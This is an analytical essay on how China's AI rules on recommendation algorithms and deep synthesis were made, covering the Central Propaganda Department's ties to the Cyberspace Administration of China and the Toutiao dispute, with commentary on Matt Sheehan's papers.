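# The Central Propaganda Department and information control in Matt Sheehan's account of China's AI rules

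## The propaganda system, the internet regulator and Sheehan's two papers

Between 2021 and 2023 China issued some of the world's first binding national rules on artificial intelligence. The first set covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos and products each user sees. The second covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to make or alter text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. The third, the Interim Measures of July 2023, covers generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted all of them. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has published two papers on where the rules came from. He starts with the Communist Party's worry about who decides what people read and watch. He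 calls the party's aim information control, which includes what gets made and promoted as well as what gets deleted.

The Central Propaganda Department, the party body that directs media, publishing and ideology, barely appears in Sheehan's account. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, lists it once, under its official English name of Publicity Department, as one of nine bodies that signed a guidance document in September 2021. His survey of the bureaucracy behind the rules covers the CAC, four other ministries and agencies, the cabinet, the legislature and two bodies created in 2023, but not the Department. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, does not mention it in the summary or the account of method, and it is not among the signatories he gives for the first two rules. Sheehan's claims about information control are therefore mostly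 about the party in general and the CAC in particular. How far they also apply to the propaganda system, meaning the Department and the offices and official media that work under its guidance, depends on how close the CAC is to the Department.

### What the Department does

The Department sets the political line for newspapers, broadcasters and publishers. It tells editors which stories to promote and which to leave alone, and has a say in who runs the main outlets. As of October 2026, its head, Li Shulei, also sat on the Political Bureau, near the very top of the party (People's Daily Online, *Symposium held to study Xi's works on culture*, 2026).

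The Department's formal reach grew in 2018, when the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) moved a good deal of authority from the State Council, China's cabinet, to the party. The reorganisation broke up the government agency that had regulated the press, publishing, radio, film and television. The law firm Covington reported in *More Officials Appointed to Lead Film and Media Authorities in China* (2018) that Department officials then took charge of two of the agency's successors, the film bureau and the press and publication administration. Zhuang Rongwen became the head of press regulation and within three months was also running the CAC.

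Sheehan writes that the party uses its newspapers and broadcasters to announce priorities and explain policies, and that a prominent article about a problem can prompt lower-level regulators to act on it or persuade companies to pull back. He therefore treats the number of times a term appears in state-run newspapers as a rough measure of the party's interest in it. The Department guides these outlets, so it is presumably responsible for some of the coverage he counts. But an article does not show who asked for it, which is one reason the Department can be important to the story and still hard to find in it.

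The Department sends instructions through the party hierarchy to editors and officials, while the CAC writes rules that bind private companies, grants licences and imposes fines, including one of US$1.2 billion on the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2022. Sometimes the two act together. In 2017 the Department, the CAC's party office and the party's personnel department jointly issued 关于规范党员干部网络行为的意见, or "Opinions on regulating the online conduct of party members and officials". It forbids members to post attacks on central policy or spread political rumours, and requires officials who open social media accounts under their job titles to report them to their party organisation. The document carries a number from the Department's series.

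### One office with two names

In *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022), Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, traces the CAC back to the propaganda system. In May 2011 the State Council's general office set up a State Internet Information Office to clean up the internet, manage online news and handle the government's online propaganda. The new office sat inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name for the party's External Propaganda Office.

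In February 2014 a new party group on cybersecurity held its first meeting. Xi Jinping chaired the group, and Liu Yunshan, the party's senior propaganda official, was one of its two deputies. Another senior propaganda official ran both the group's office and the State Internet Information Office. That August the State Council reorganised the State Internet Information Office and gave it the English name Cyberspace Administration of China, though its Chinese name has stayed the same. In 2018 the party upgraded the group to a permanent commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

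The resulting organisation uses one name for party business (Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission) and another for government business (CAC). A State Council notice of March 2018 described it as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the institutions directly under the party's Central Committee. When Horsley wrote, the banner on its website alternated between the State Council's logo and a hammer and sickle.

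In Horsley's reading, the CAC is formally not an administrative agency, even when it does an agency's work. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two laws of 2021, on data security and personal information, gave it broad coordinating powers. It usually publishes draft rules for comment and often issues the final versions together with ministries. But it does not publish an organisation chart, a budget or the document that normally sets out a Chinese agency's duties and staffing, and it withheld the full DiDi decision on national security grounds. Court rulings leave it unclear whether anyone can sue the CAC. A 2019 judgment held that its counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative organ open to lawsuits, while in a 2020 case the Shanghai counterpart apparently accepted its status as a defendant. Horsley found no suit against the central office.

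The CAC does more than make rules. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) lists technical bodies under its direct authority, including the national emergency response team for computer security and TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that writes the technical tests behind the AI rules. The CAC is also the majority owner of an investment fund with stakes in ByteDance and Weibo, according to Lingua Sinica, a reference site on Chinese-language media. The stakes are "golden shares", small holdings that carry special rights.

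This secrecy makes Chinese AI rules harder to explain. The CAC publishes drafts and final texts, which outsiders can compare with what scholars and journalists were writing at the time, but it does not publish its exchanges with the commission above it. As of 2022, Horsley could not find a report of any commission meeting. Public influences on a rule are therefore much easier to document than private ones, so an account based on documents will tend to give the public ones more weight than they may deserve.

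### The same people in both places

The strongest link between the CAC and the Department is that everyone who has run the internet office since 2011 has also been a deputy head of the Department.

The first, Wang Chen, held the Department post while heading the State Council Information Office and the External Propaganda Office. Lu Wei followed in 2013. The South China Morning Post's *China's powerful internet tsar steps aside* calls him the CAC's first director, which is right if one counts from 2014, when the new English name was introduced. He was still a deputy head of the Department when he left the CAC in June 2016. His successor, Xu Lin, had been propaganda chief in Shanghai and became a deputy head of the Department the year he took over the CAC, according to a Voice of America report summarised by Chinascope. Zhuang Rongwen took over in the summer of 2018. Cao (2018), in *New head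 for cyberspace watchdog*, notes that he was already a deputy head of the Department and head of the press and publication administration.

Zhuang's first major statement in the job was an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018), which introduces and translates the essay, explains that it set out how the party should control information online and do more about new social media. Zhuang still held the job eight years later, when *Qiushi* published another of his essays, 以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民 ("Better serving the country and benefiting the people by governing the online environment"), on December 1, 2026. The journal listed him as deputy head of the Department, head of the commission's office and head of the CAC, the same order Horsley had found in 2022. In that essay Zhuang writes that online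 governance used to deal mainly with information and now extends to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

An official from the party's anti-corruption team stationed in the Department attended a CAC meeting on November 5, 2026, according to the CAC's notice (2026), so the same inspectors probably oversee both organisations. But the government still has a role in the CAC, because the State Council appoints its deputy directors. In September 2026 the Council replaced Niu Yibing with Zhang Yongjun, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

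The overlap makes it very unlikely that the CAC would write a rule on online content without knowing what the Department wanted, but it does not show that the Department asked for any particular rule. Zhuang is Li Shulei's deputy in one job and runs the office of a separate party commission in another, and we cannot tell from his titles which of those jobs a given sentence in a regulation came from.

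### Two papers and a plan for three

Sheehan planned a series of three papers. The first, from July 2023, is an overview of the rules and of the people and institutions that shape them. It came out just before the final Interim Measures, so it covers the stricter draft of April 2023. The second, from February 2024, is a detailed history of the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. The third was to examine the debates over the generative AI regulation, but it is not clear whether he published it.

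Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He starts from the finished regulation, splits it into terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one back to its source. For example, "algorithmic recommendation", from the title of the first rule, is an unusual enough phrase in Chinese that he could look for its first appearances in state media, which led him to a dispute over a news app in 2017. The method works much less well on stock phrases. The same rule requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy", but party language of that kind appears in so many documents that finding an earlier use proves very little. The provisions containing such language are the closest to the Department's work, so the method is less useful for studying its role.

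Sheehan organises his findings with a four-layer model he calls the policy funnel. The April 2023 draft on generative AI is a convenient example.

The top layer is real-world events and conditions. The event here was ChatGPT and the public excitement that followed, and the conditions included China's standing in AI and its growth prospects, which limited the economic cost a rule could impose. The second layer is Xi Jinping and party ideology, which determine what counts as a problem and which answers are acceptable. The third is the "world of ideas", where scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue about what to do. The fourth is the party and state bureaucracies, which turn some of those ideas into rules. Sheehan thinks proposals "pinball" between layers rather than travel neatly from top to bottom. Most of the activity on AI had so far taken place in the last two layers.

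That last claim goes against a common assumption that Xi decides everything. Sheehan grants that Xi has micromanaged other matters, such as the crackdown on private tutoring, and that nobody in the system will contradict his stated wishes. But state media had not credited Xi with directing the AI regulations, though they often credit him with directing other policies, and the texts lacked the uncompromising style of his known interventions. Sheehan also traces many provisions to think tanks and academics. I would give this last point the most weight because it rests on documents, while the other two rest on the absence of something.

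### How he ranks the motives

Sheehan finds three main goals behind the rules and one minor one. The first and "overriding" goal is to make the technology serve the party's agenda, above all information control and the political stability the party expects from it. His main evidence is that China began by regulating the algorithms that spread content online, when it could have begun with self-driving cars or medical software.

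This is good evidence about the CAC but weaker evidence about the party-state (the party and government together). Sheehan himself says that the CAC exists to control online content, so it would probably start there whatever the leadership's wider priorities were. The evidence is also limited because the 2024 paper restricts the series to rules that the CAC drafted for public-facing algorithms and generative AI. This leaves out fields such as medicine and autonomous vehicles, where other concerns may well come first.

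The second goal is to address AI's social, ethical and economic harms. Sheehan thinks foreign observers often overlook it. Chinese academics, journalists and officials work under tight political limits, but in his view they are "genuinely grappling" with how AI affects people's lives, and he points to the protections for workers whose schedules and pay are set by algorithms. The third goal is to help China lead the world in developing and using AI, which the State Council's 2017 AI plan set as a target for 2030. This goal conflicts with the first, most visibly in the argument over how strictly to regulate chatbots. The ranking describes the rules as they stood in mid-2023, and Sheehan's view has since changed.

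Leadership in regulating AI comes last, as a "nice-to-have". American and Chinese politicians like to talk about it, but China's rules are a poor fit for a country trying to set a global example. Recommendation algorithms were not a major topic in the international debate, the regulation on them never uses the term "artificial intelligence", and hardly anyone outside China had heard of "deep synthesis". Chinese policy analysts had hoped to let Europe go first and learn from the EU's AI Act, but the act took too long.

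## 2016 to 2020: how a dispute over a news app became a regulatory agenda

Sheehan's best evidence that information control came first is a change in how Chinese state media covered recommendation algorithms. He searched for "algorithmic recommendation" and "recommendation algorithm" and found that the terms appeared only about once every couple of months between 2014 and 2016, usually in passing, in articles on business or technology. The number of articles rose in late 2016 and early 2017. Many of the new ones were about the technology's risks, and several attacked a single news app, Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines").

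ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Toutiao in 2012. The app gathered news and other content, and software chose what to show each person. "No one sees the same page," the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, said in 2014 (Qu and Shen, *Controlling hearts and minds*). By 2016, Toutiao was the most popular news app in China. That year the company claimed 175 million monthly users, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on the app (TechNode 2017).

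### The missing editor-in-chief

In December 2016 Zhang gave a long interview to the business magazine *Caijing*. He described Toutiao as a neutral platform whose algorithm matched people with whatever interested them, high-minded or vulgar. He said Toutiao was not a media company and did not need an editor-in-chief, and he did not think it should guide its users or teach them values.

Zhang said this at a bad time, because Xi Jinping had recently told official news outlets that their surname must be "the party". Nine days after the interview came out, the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, ran an editorial that directly contradicted Zhang without naming Toutiao. The newspaper argued that public opinion needs active guidance to defuse social conflict, and that the spread of algorithms made it more important to have editors-in-chief "who can guard, guide, and lead".

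Official media kept up the criticism through the spring and summer of 2017. From September 18 to 20, the newspaper's website published an article a day against recommendation algorithms. The first, "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content", blamed the spread of vulgar material on the replacement of human editors and again called for an editor-in-chief. The second was about the "information cocoon", in which readers never meet views other than their own. The third covered copyright and the harm to content creators, and ended with a call for companies to discipline themselves and for the government to improve its rules.

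Toutiao tried to make peace that same month by holding a forum on using AI against fake news, where executives showed off an "anti-rumour database". Laskai's *Arguing with Robots* lists officials from the Central Propaganda Department, the CAC and the press and broadcasting regulator among the audience. This is one of the few times the Department appears directly in the story, although it attended as the company's guest.

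The forum did not help much. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned managers from Toutiao and another app and reprimanded them for spreading vulgar content and running an online news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao closed its "Society" channel and gave users a new default channel, which promoted news that suited the party and was called "New Era", after one of Xi's slogans.

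In January 2018 a senior Toutiao engineer explained the basics of the app's algorithm at a public event in Beijing. In late March the state broadcaster CCTV accused the app of showing users dubious medical advertisements. In April the CAC and the broadcasting regulator each summoned the company, and a few days later the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Three other apps disappeared from the stores at the same time, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). The broadcasting regulator then permanently closed another ByteDance app, the joke-sharing service Neihan Duanzi.

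Zhang apologised at about four in the morning on April 11, 2018. In David Bandurski's translation for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, Zhang confessed to a "deviation from public opinion guidance" and to relying too much on technology. He promised to distribute more material from "authoritative media", which in China means party-controlled outlets, and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. He also promised to strengthen "the editor-in-chief responsibility system", although he had said sixteen months earlier that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief.

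### Why an algorithm was a political problem

Sheehan attributes the crackdown to the party's loss of control over which news stories got prominence. The party had largely held that control since 1949. Private media and then websites weakened it, but a person still chose which stories to feature, and the party could hold that person responsible. On Toutiao, software chose stories based on each reader's interests. No person had picked a given story, and there was no longer a single front page where the party could place its own. A Chinese friend of Laskai's liked the app because it filtered out the "brainwashing media", by which he meant state media.

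The claim about responsibility is a little too strong if taken literally, because officials could still hold Zhang responsible, and in April 2018 they did so very effectively. But they no longer had someone who decided how to treat a particular story on a particular day and whom they could call beforehand. If they had told Zhang to give one speech more prominence, nothing would have happened until his engineers changed how the system ranked content. The remedies fit this narrower reading. The extra reviewers and the stronger editor-in-chief meant that people again made decisions software had been making, and the default channel again gave users something like a common front page.

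Sheehan does not treat the other complaints as pretexts. Dubious medical advertising was a serious matter, since a student had died in 2016 after a treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. After the CCTV programme, Beijing's commercial authorities fined ByteDance 944,000 yuan (about US$150,000), according to CGTN's *Toutiao CEO apologizes for vulgar content found on its jokes app*. Copyright was a real problem too. The streaming company iQIYI later sued ByteDance over clips from a hit drama that Toutiao had recommended to its users, in what a commentary translated by the think tank CSIS calls China's first algorithm recommendation case.

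Toutiao showed vulgar content because it drew viewers. An employee of a different app told Sheehan that his team put more sexual material into people's feeds whenever the number of monthly users dipped. *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology*, by Meng and Dai, reports that Zhang told investors viewership fell steeply in internal tests when Toutiao served current affairs or science instead.

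Sheehan ranks control above all this mostly because the complaint that algorithms were deciding what people saw is the one that later shaped the rules. Some evidence from 2017 and 2018 also supports his ranking. The authorities already had ways to deal with false advertising and piracy, and the advertising fine was trivial for a company that Laskai says was worth US$20 billion. Officials also weren't hostile to AI in general. The State Council published its ambitious AI plan in July 2017, and Laskai points out that the government was giving data and contracts to companies working on voice and face recognition.

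Vulgarity is harder to separate from control, because it was one of the official grounds for the December summons and Zhang's apology refers to it repeatedly. The party also regards both as matters of correct values. But the company also promised more party news, which it would not have needed to do if vulgarity had been its only problem.

### The limits of newspaper evidence

The term search is suggestive but weak evidence on its own. Toutiao became China's most popular news app in the same period, so newspapers would have written more about its algorithm in any case, and the change in tone is stronger evidence than the change in numbers. Sheehan also describes the early articles as "forward-looking", meaning that they prepared the ground for policy, which is easier to see once the policy exists. His two papers differ slightly on the dates. In the first (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), the term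 emerges in the 2017 backlash, while the second finds it in use from 2014, so the phrase is older than the dispute that made it political.

We also don't know whether the Department, which guides official media, ordered any of these articles. The links in Sheehan's second paper lead to the opinion section of the *People's Daily* website. Laskai calls the newspaper "semi-authoritative" and thinks the byline on the first September article, Yu Sheng, is probably a pseudonym. The newspaper also had its own grievance, since Toutiao was competing with it for readers.

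That grievance is clear in a *People's Daily* commentary of July 6, 2017, "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", which the China Media Project has translated. The writer, Lu Hong, complains about low-quality content and asks "media people" whether they will let clicks rule them. He wants the traditional press to adopt new technology without giving up its "independent spirits", and he does not mention the party's guidance of public opinion. Bandurski, introducing the translation, says only that "perhaps" the propaganda authorities were beginning to see personalised news as a threat to that guidance. This is a reasonable guess, but one could also read the piece as a newspaperman's complaint about a rival.

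State media also wanted personalised feeds, for attention and relevance if not for revenue. This finding comes from a study in the Columbia Journalism Review, for which researchers interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in 2019 and 2020, including editors at state outlets. Official restrictions on original reporting by internet companies made the platforms depend on publishers for serious news, and the publishers needed the platforms to reach people. Sheehan's inference therefore needs narrowing, because the party could accept personalised news as long as it had a say in what the software favoured.

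Chinese scholars have since described the problem much as Sheehan does. Jiang Junming (2024), of Jiangsu University's school of Marxism, argues that recommendation algorithms transfer the gatekeeper's role and weaken the hold of mainstream ideology. Wan Xinrong (2024), at the equivalent school of Sun Yat-sen University, quotes Xi on the need to steer algorithms with "mainstream values" to improve the guidance of public opinion. Xi's remark is better evidence of the party's view than scholarly commentaries are. But both articles came out after the rules, from institutions that exist partly to expound official doctrine, so they are a poor guide to what officials were thinking in 2017.

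Zhang's apology is probably the best single piece of evidence from the time. He wrote it under pressure, so it is not reliable evidence of what he believed. But he had strong reason to work out what officials wanted to hear, and he mentioned public opinion guidance, party media and an editor-in-chief as well as vulgarity and false advertising.

### Face swaps and privacy

Information control explains the regulation of deepfakes less well. In February 2019 an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another actress, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He took it down and apologised within two days.

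Chinese state media had only just begun covering the subject. The first article Sheehan found, from August 2018, was about an American military research project to detect fake videos, and nearly all the early coverage drew on American work. One newspaper cited an explainer from Carnegie, Sheehan's employer.

The first legal response concerned people's rights over their own image. In April 2019, a legislative subcommittee working on the civil code announced an amendment that banned the use of "information technology fabrication" to infringe those rights. The subcommittee said that "some ministries" had asked for something to be done about face-swapping. In August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. Critics worried about users' privacy and misinformation, and journalists soon asked the CAC's deputy director whether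 he would regulate it.

Sheehan is not quite consistent about why deepfakes became a concern. In his first paper, he writes that the party identified them as a major threat to its "information environment". In the second, he writes that they "first arose as a threat to citizen privacy", but also that worries about online content initially prompted both sets of rules. The events he describes better support the privacy explanation. The emphasis seems to have changed with the institution. Legislators revising the civil code wrote a rule about likeness, while the CAC, which regulates online content, wrote one about fake news.

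### From complaints to an agenda

The CAC had started work on both technologies before Zao appeared. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to form a "Cyberspace Technical Committee". Several ministries had set up the alliance two years earlier to bring together companies, universities and government. A think tank under the industry ministry led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. Sheehan reconstructs the committee's first year from a slide deck that the alliance put online in 2020.

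The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms for companies to sign, committing them to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for algorithms in news and finance, and by 2020 the alliance was offering an official certificate for trustworthy news recommendation. The certificate did not give companies full legal protection, but it helped them sell to government buyers and gave a hint of where regulation was going.

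The committee mostly collected information on deepfakes. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting them, and it began designing tests for the detectors. A third line of work, on using AI to find illegal content, had less to do with the later rules. Sheehan thinks the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out ideas. The slides do not show which of those ideas the CAC adopted.

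Meanwhile the CAC issued two regulations. The first, on online audiovisual services, came out in November 2019 and was co-signed by the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. It banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with it. Sheehan thinks the regulation was probably a "slapdash" response to the outcry over Zao. It was vague about which applications it covered and what the labels should look like.

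The second regulation, from December 2019, is much better evidence for Sheehan's view of the Toutiao affair. It divided online content into positive, negative and illegal, and required companies to use their personalisation algorithms to "actively present" the first, resist the second and keep out the third. They also had to intervene manually so that lists of hot topics and top searches showed politically desirable material. Rules against pornography, piracy or false advertising would only have required companies to remove content, but this regulation controlled what they promoted, a power he says Toutiao had taken from the party. The regulation mentioned users' right to make their own selections, but did not explain what that meant.

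Covid-19 slowed the work in the first half of 2020. In December the party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. It gave legislators and regulators a very long list of matters to deal with, including recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a section on internet law.

Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had made itself the main regulator for both subjects since 2017 and had now got them onto the party leadership's agenda. He may be right, but the outline does not record who proposed the two items. The Department could have asked for them, or the leadership could have chosen them itself. Either way, the CAC now had a mandate from the Central Committee, and an article published alongside its deep synthesis rule later cited that mandate.

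## 2021 and 2022: who wrote the first two rules, and what went into them

The Central Committee's mandate of December 2020 did not specify what the new rules should contain, so the CAC spent the next two years working out their content. It published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and finalized it at the end of the year. It then published a draft rule on deep synthesis in January 2022 and the final version that November. People outside the government contributed substantially to both texts, which is Sheehan's main reason for thinking that China's AI rules are not simply imposed from the top.

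### How the CAC drafts a rule

Most of the drafting happens in private. Sheehan, who spoke to some of the advisers involved, says it starts with one of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus. The final text of a rule does not name the lead bureau, but the public draft gives an address for comments. Judging by those addresses, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the first two rules, and the bureau for cybersecurity coordination drafted the later one on generative AI.

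The lead bureau needs help because the CAC knows much more about controlling online content than about machine learning or the law of algorithms. For a single rule it may consult more than a hundred people from universities, think tanks and companies, some of whom offer general comments while others write parts of the text. The choice of experts depends partly on whom the bureau's head already knows, and the CAC does not always publish their names.

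The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries and agencies, and finally to the public. After the comment period, the CAC revises the text and sends it to the ministries again. Some ministries sign the final version, which commits them to it and gives the CAC more help enforcing it.

The recommendation rule followed this course. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), the CAC issued the draft alone on August 27, 2021, and took comments until September 26. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the final rule shows that a CAC meeting approved the text on November 16 and that three other bodies agreed to it: the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law. Zhuang Rongwen signed for the CAC on December 31, together with the heads of the other three, and the rule took effect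 on March 1, 2022.

Outsiders can compare the draft with the final rule, but not the stages in between. The final rule added a ban on algorithmically generated fake news and an article on the needs of older users, and dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The maximum fine rose from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, still far less than ByteDance had paid over its medical advertisements in 2018.

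### What went into the recommendation rule

Sheehan treats the content requirements as the rule's original purpose and most of its other provisions as additions. Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to set up manual intervention and to present suitable material on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Companies that carry news need a licence and may distribute news only from state-approved outlets. Much of this repeats the CAC's regulation of December 2019.

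Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate search rankings or lists of hot topics to influence public opinion. Read with Article 11, this means that the CAC objected to companies interfering with an algorithm's choices for their own purposes, but not to human interference in general. That fits Sheehan's view that the party wanted to regain its power to decide what gets prominence.

Article 15 bars companies from using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks SAMR probably asked for it, since SAMR signed only the final version and was running a campaign against the big internet platforms at the time. This is plausible, but the change was smaller than he implies. Article 13 of the CAC's August draft already banned "improper competition" and "self-preferencing" (favouring one's own products). The final version dropped self-preferencing, moved competition into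 its own article, and added monopoly and interference with rivals' services. SAMR may well have wanted the stronger version, and it could also have raised competition earlier, when the CAC first sent the draft round the ministries.

Other provisions protect customers. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags a company uses to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. Companies may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Sheehan connects the pricing ban to the same campaign against the platforms. In January 2021 the China Consumers Association had also published a 14-point document on how algorithms infringed shoppers' rights and asked for stronger regulatory powers, according to Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021).

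### The delivery workers

Article 20 has the least to do with online content. It says that companies using algorithms to assign work must protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and improve the systems that distribute orders and set wages and hours.

Sheehan traces this article to "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. It covered Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that controlled about 98 percent of food delivery in China. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that drivers ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines. The reporters interviewed dozens of drivers, company employees and academics, and drew on research by sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

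Sheehan and Du (2022) report in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that the article had more than three million views on the social media site Weibo within a month. Meituan responded by giving drivers eight minutes of "flexible time". Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, and critics complained that the company was passing the problem on to its customers. State media also criticized the companies, and a well-known television anchor told them to treat workers as people rather than machines.

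In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month SAMR, the CAC and five other bodies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and to adopt a "moderate" one. The CAC released its draft rule in August with an article on workers, and the final version of that article explicitly mentioned pay and rest.

This is the best-supported example in Sheehan's account. People who had advised on the drafting told him that the *Renwu* article was the reason for the provision, whereas he infers the origin of the competition article from who signed and when. He adds that the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion.

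The example also has political limits. Sheehan and Du point out that the article appeared just as the leadership was turning against the big technology companies, and that it might have been too inflammatory to publish a few years earlier. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publishing house, and censors had removed its interview with a coronavirus whistleblower earlier in 2020. They left this article up, and official media reprinted it. The propaganda system therefore at least tolerated the outcry, but police detained drivers who organised strikes.

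### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The second rule got its name, and perhaps its scope, from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large entertainment business. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report on AI-generated content. The institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and unfair to a technology with many legitimate uses, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. It acknowledged the dangers of fraud and misinformation but advised governments not to rush to regulate.

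Sheehan found no earlier use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media. The Central Committee still used "deepfakes" in December 2020, seven months after the report, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term throughout. Sheehan doesn't know how it got there. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from the experts they consulted. Either way, the CAC departed from the wording of its mandate, which suggests that it was doing more than carrying out instructions.

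The rule may have ended up broader than Tencent wanted. The company's report described many uses of AI besides face-swapping, and the rule covers most of them, including text generation. Sheehan suggests that Tencent helped make the regulation milder but much broader, though he allows that the CAC may have planned to make it that broad anyway.

The final rule, which the CAC signed with the industry and public security ministries, combines political demands with measures against fraud and abuse. Providers must keep to the "correct political direction", may not produce fake news, and must review users' requests and the system's output. Users must register under their real names, and providers must remind anyone editing a person's face or other biometric features to get that person's consent. All generated material needs a digital watermark, and material that could mislead the public also needs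 a visible label. Tools that alter biometric features, or that could affect national security or "the nation's image", need a security assessment.

### The algorithm registry

Both rules require companies to file certain algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of starting a service. The duty applies to algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", so the test for filing is political influence. In practice the registry covered more than these, including delivery algorithms filed by Meituan and Ele.me.

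A company must give the algorithm's type and use and attach a report assessing its security. The first filings the CAC published, in August 2022, contained only short, non-technical descriptions, but the CAC asks for much more than it publishes. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the system using the registry's user manual. The manual's screenshots show questions about biometric and identity data, and companies must list the open-source and in-house datasets they used for training. Each filing covers one algorithm, and Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five for one app.

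It is not clear how much the CAC could do with this information at first. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites, ByteDance's representatives had to explain the technology with metaphors because the officials they met understood so little of it. The registry became more important later, when officials began to use it rather like a licensing system.

Sheehan offers two possible origins for the algorithm registry. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one in 2016, after the death of a student who had found his treatment through Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry, nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered search results for money. The other possible origin is a list New York City had begun to keep of the algorithms its agencies used. An expert mentioned that list to the CAC during the drafting.

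Neither origin is certain, and the CAC hardly needed a foreign model. Chinese authorities already kept registers of websites, construction projects and car colours, and the CAC had set one up for blockchain services in 2019. The comparison with New York is more useful for showing that the Chinese registry leaves out the government's own algorithms, which New York's list discloses to residents. China's registry covers private companies and gives most of the information to the state.

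### The documents the Department signed

The Central Propaganda Department signed neither rule, but in the summer of 2021 it signed two other documents that dealt with recommendation algorithms.

The first document, on arts criticism, came out at the beginning of August, more than three weeks before the CAC's draft. The Department issued it with the culture ministry, the broadcasting regulator and the official associations of artists and writers. Most of it concerned reviewers, who were to value a work's effect on society above its online traffic. But Caixin reported that it also called for "comprehensive governance" of algorithmic recommendation to stop "erroneous content" from spreading. Qu treats this as the policy's main news in *China's top propaganda agencies want to limit the role of algorithms*, and suggests that it could raise costs for ByteDance and Tencent.

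That probably gives too much weight to one passage. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China issues guideline to strengthen literary criticism* (2021), doesn't mention algorithms, and Caixin could not tell what the policy would mean for companies. The passage does show that the Department had taken a public position on algorithms before the CAC published its draft.

The second document, the guidance on algorithms of September 17, 2021, is more substantial. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) lists the Department second among the nine signatories, after the CAC. The guidance sets a goal of building a full system for governing algorithms in about three years. It puts "ideological security" first among the interests that misused algorithms threaten, ahead of fairness and users' rights. Officials are to assess ideological risks, and companies are to use algorithms to spread "positive energy"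 more precisely and effectively. Propaganda departments come immediately after the internet regulator's offices in the list of supervising bodies.

The South China Morning Post described the guidance as a plan to bring algorithms under state control. Much of the text fits that description, but it also calls for companies to explain their algorithms' results and promotes Chinese innovation and intellectual property.

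Sheehan's second paper sets the guidance aside because it contains only general principles. That is reasonable in a study of specific provisions, but his history then leaves out the clearest public sign of the Department's interest. The guidance gives the propaganda system a continuing role in supervising algorithms, which readers would not learn from the second paper.

The guidance's effect on the recommendation rule is harder to show. The guidance appeared while the draft rule was still open for public comment, but the draft already contained the main content duties, and their wording hardly changed afterwards. Two later changes do resemble the guidance. The final rule added ethics reviews to companies' duties and moved "Socialist core values" from the end of the opening statement of purpose to near the beginning. But the ethics reviews could have come from the science ministry, which also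 signed the guidance and had published its own draft on technology ethics in July. "Socialist core values" is the sort of stock phrase that Sheehan's method cannot trace.

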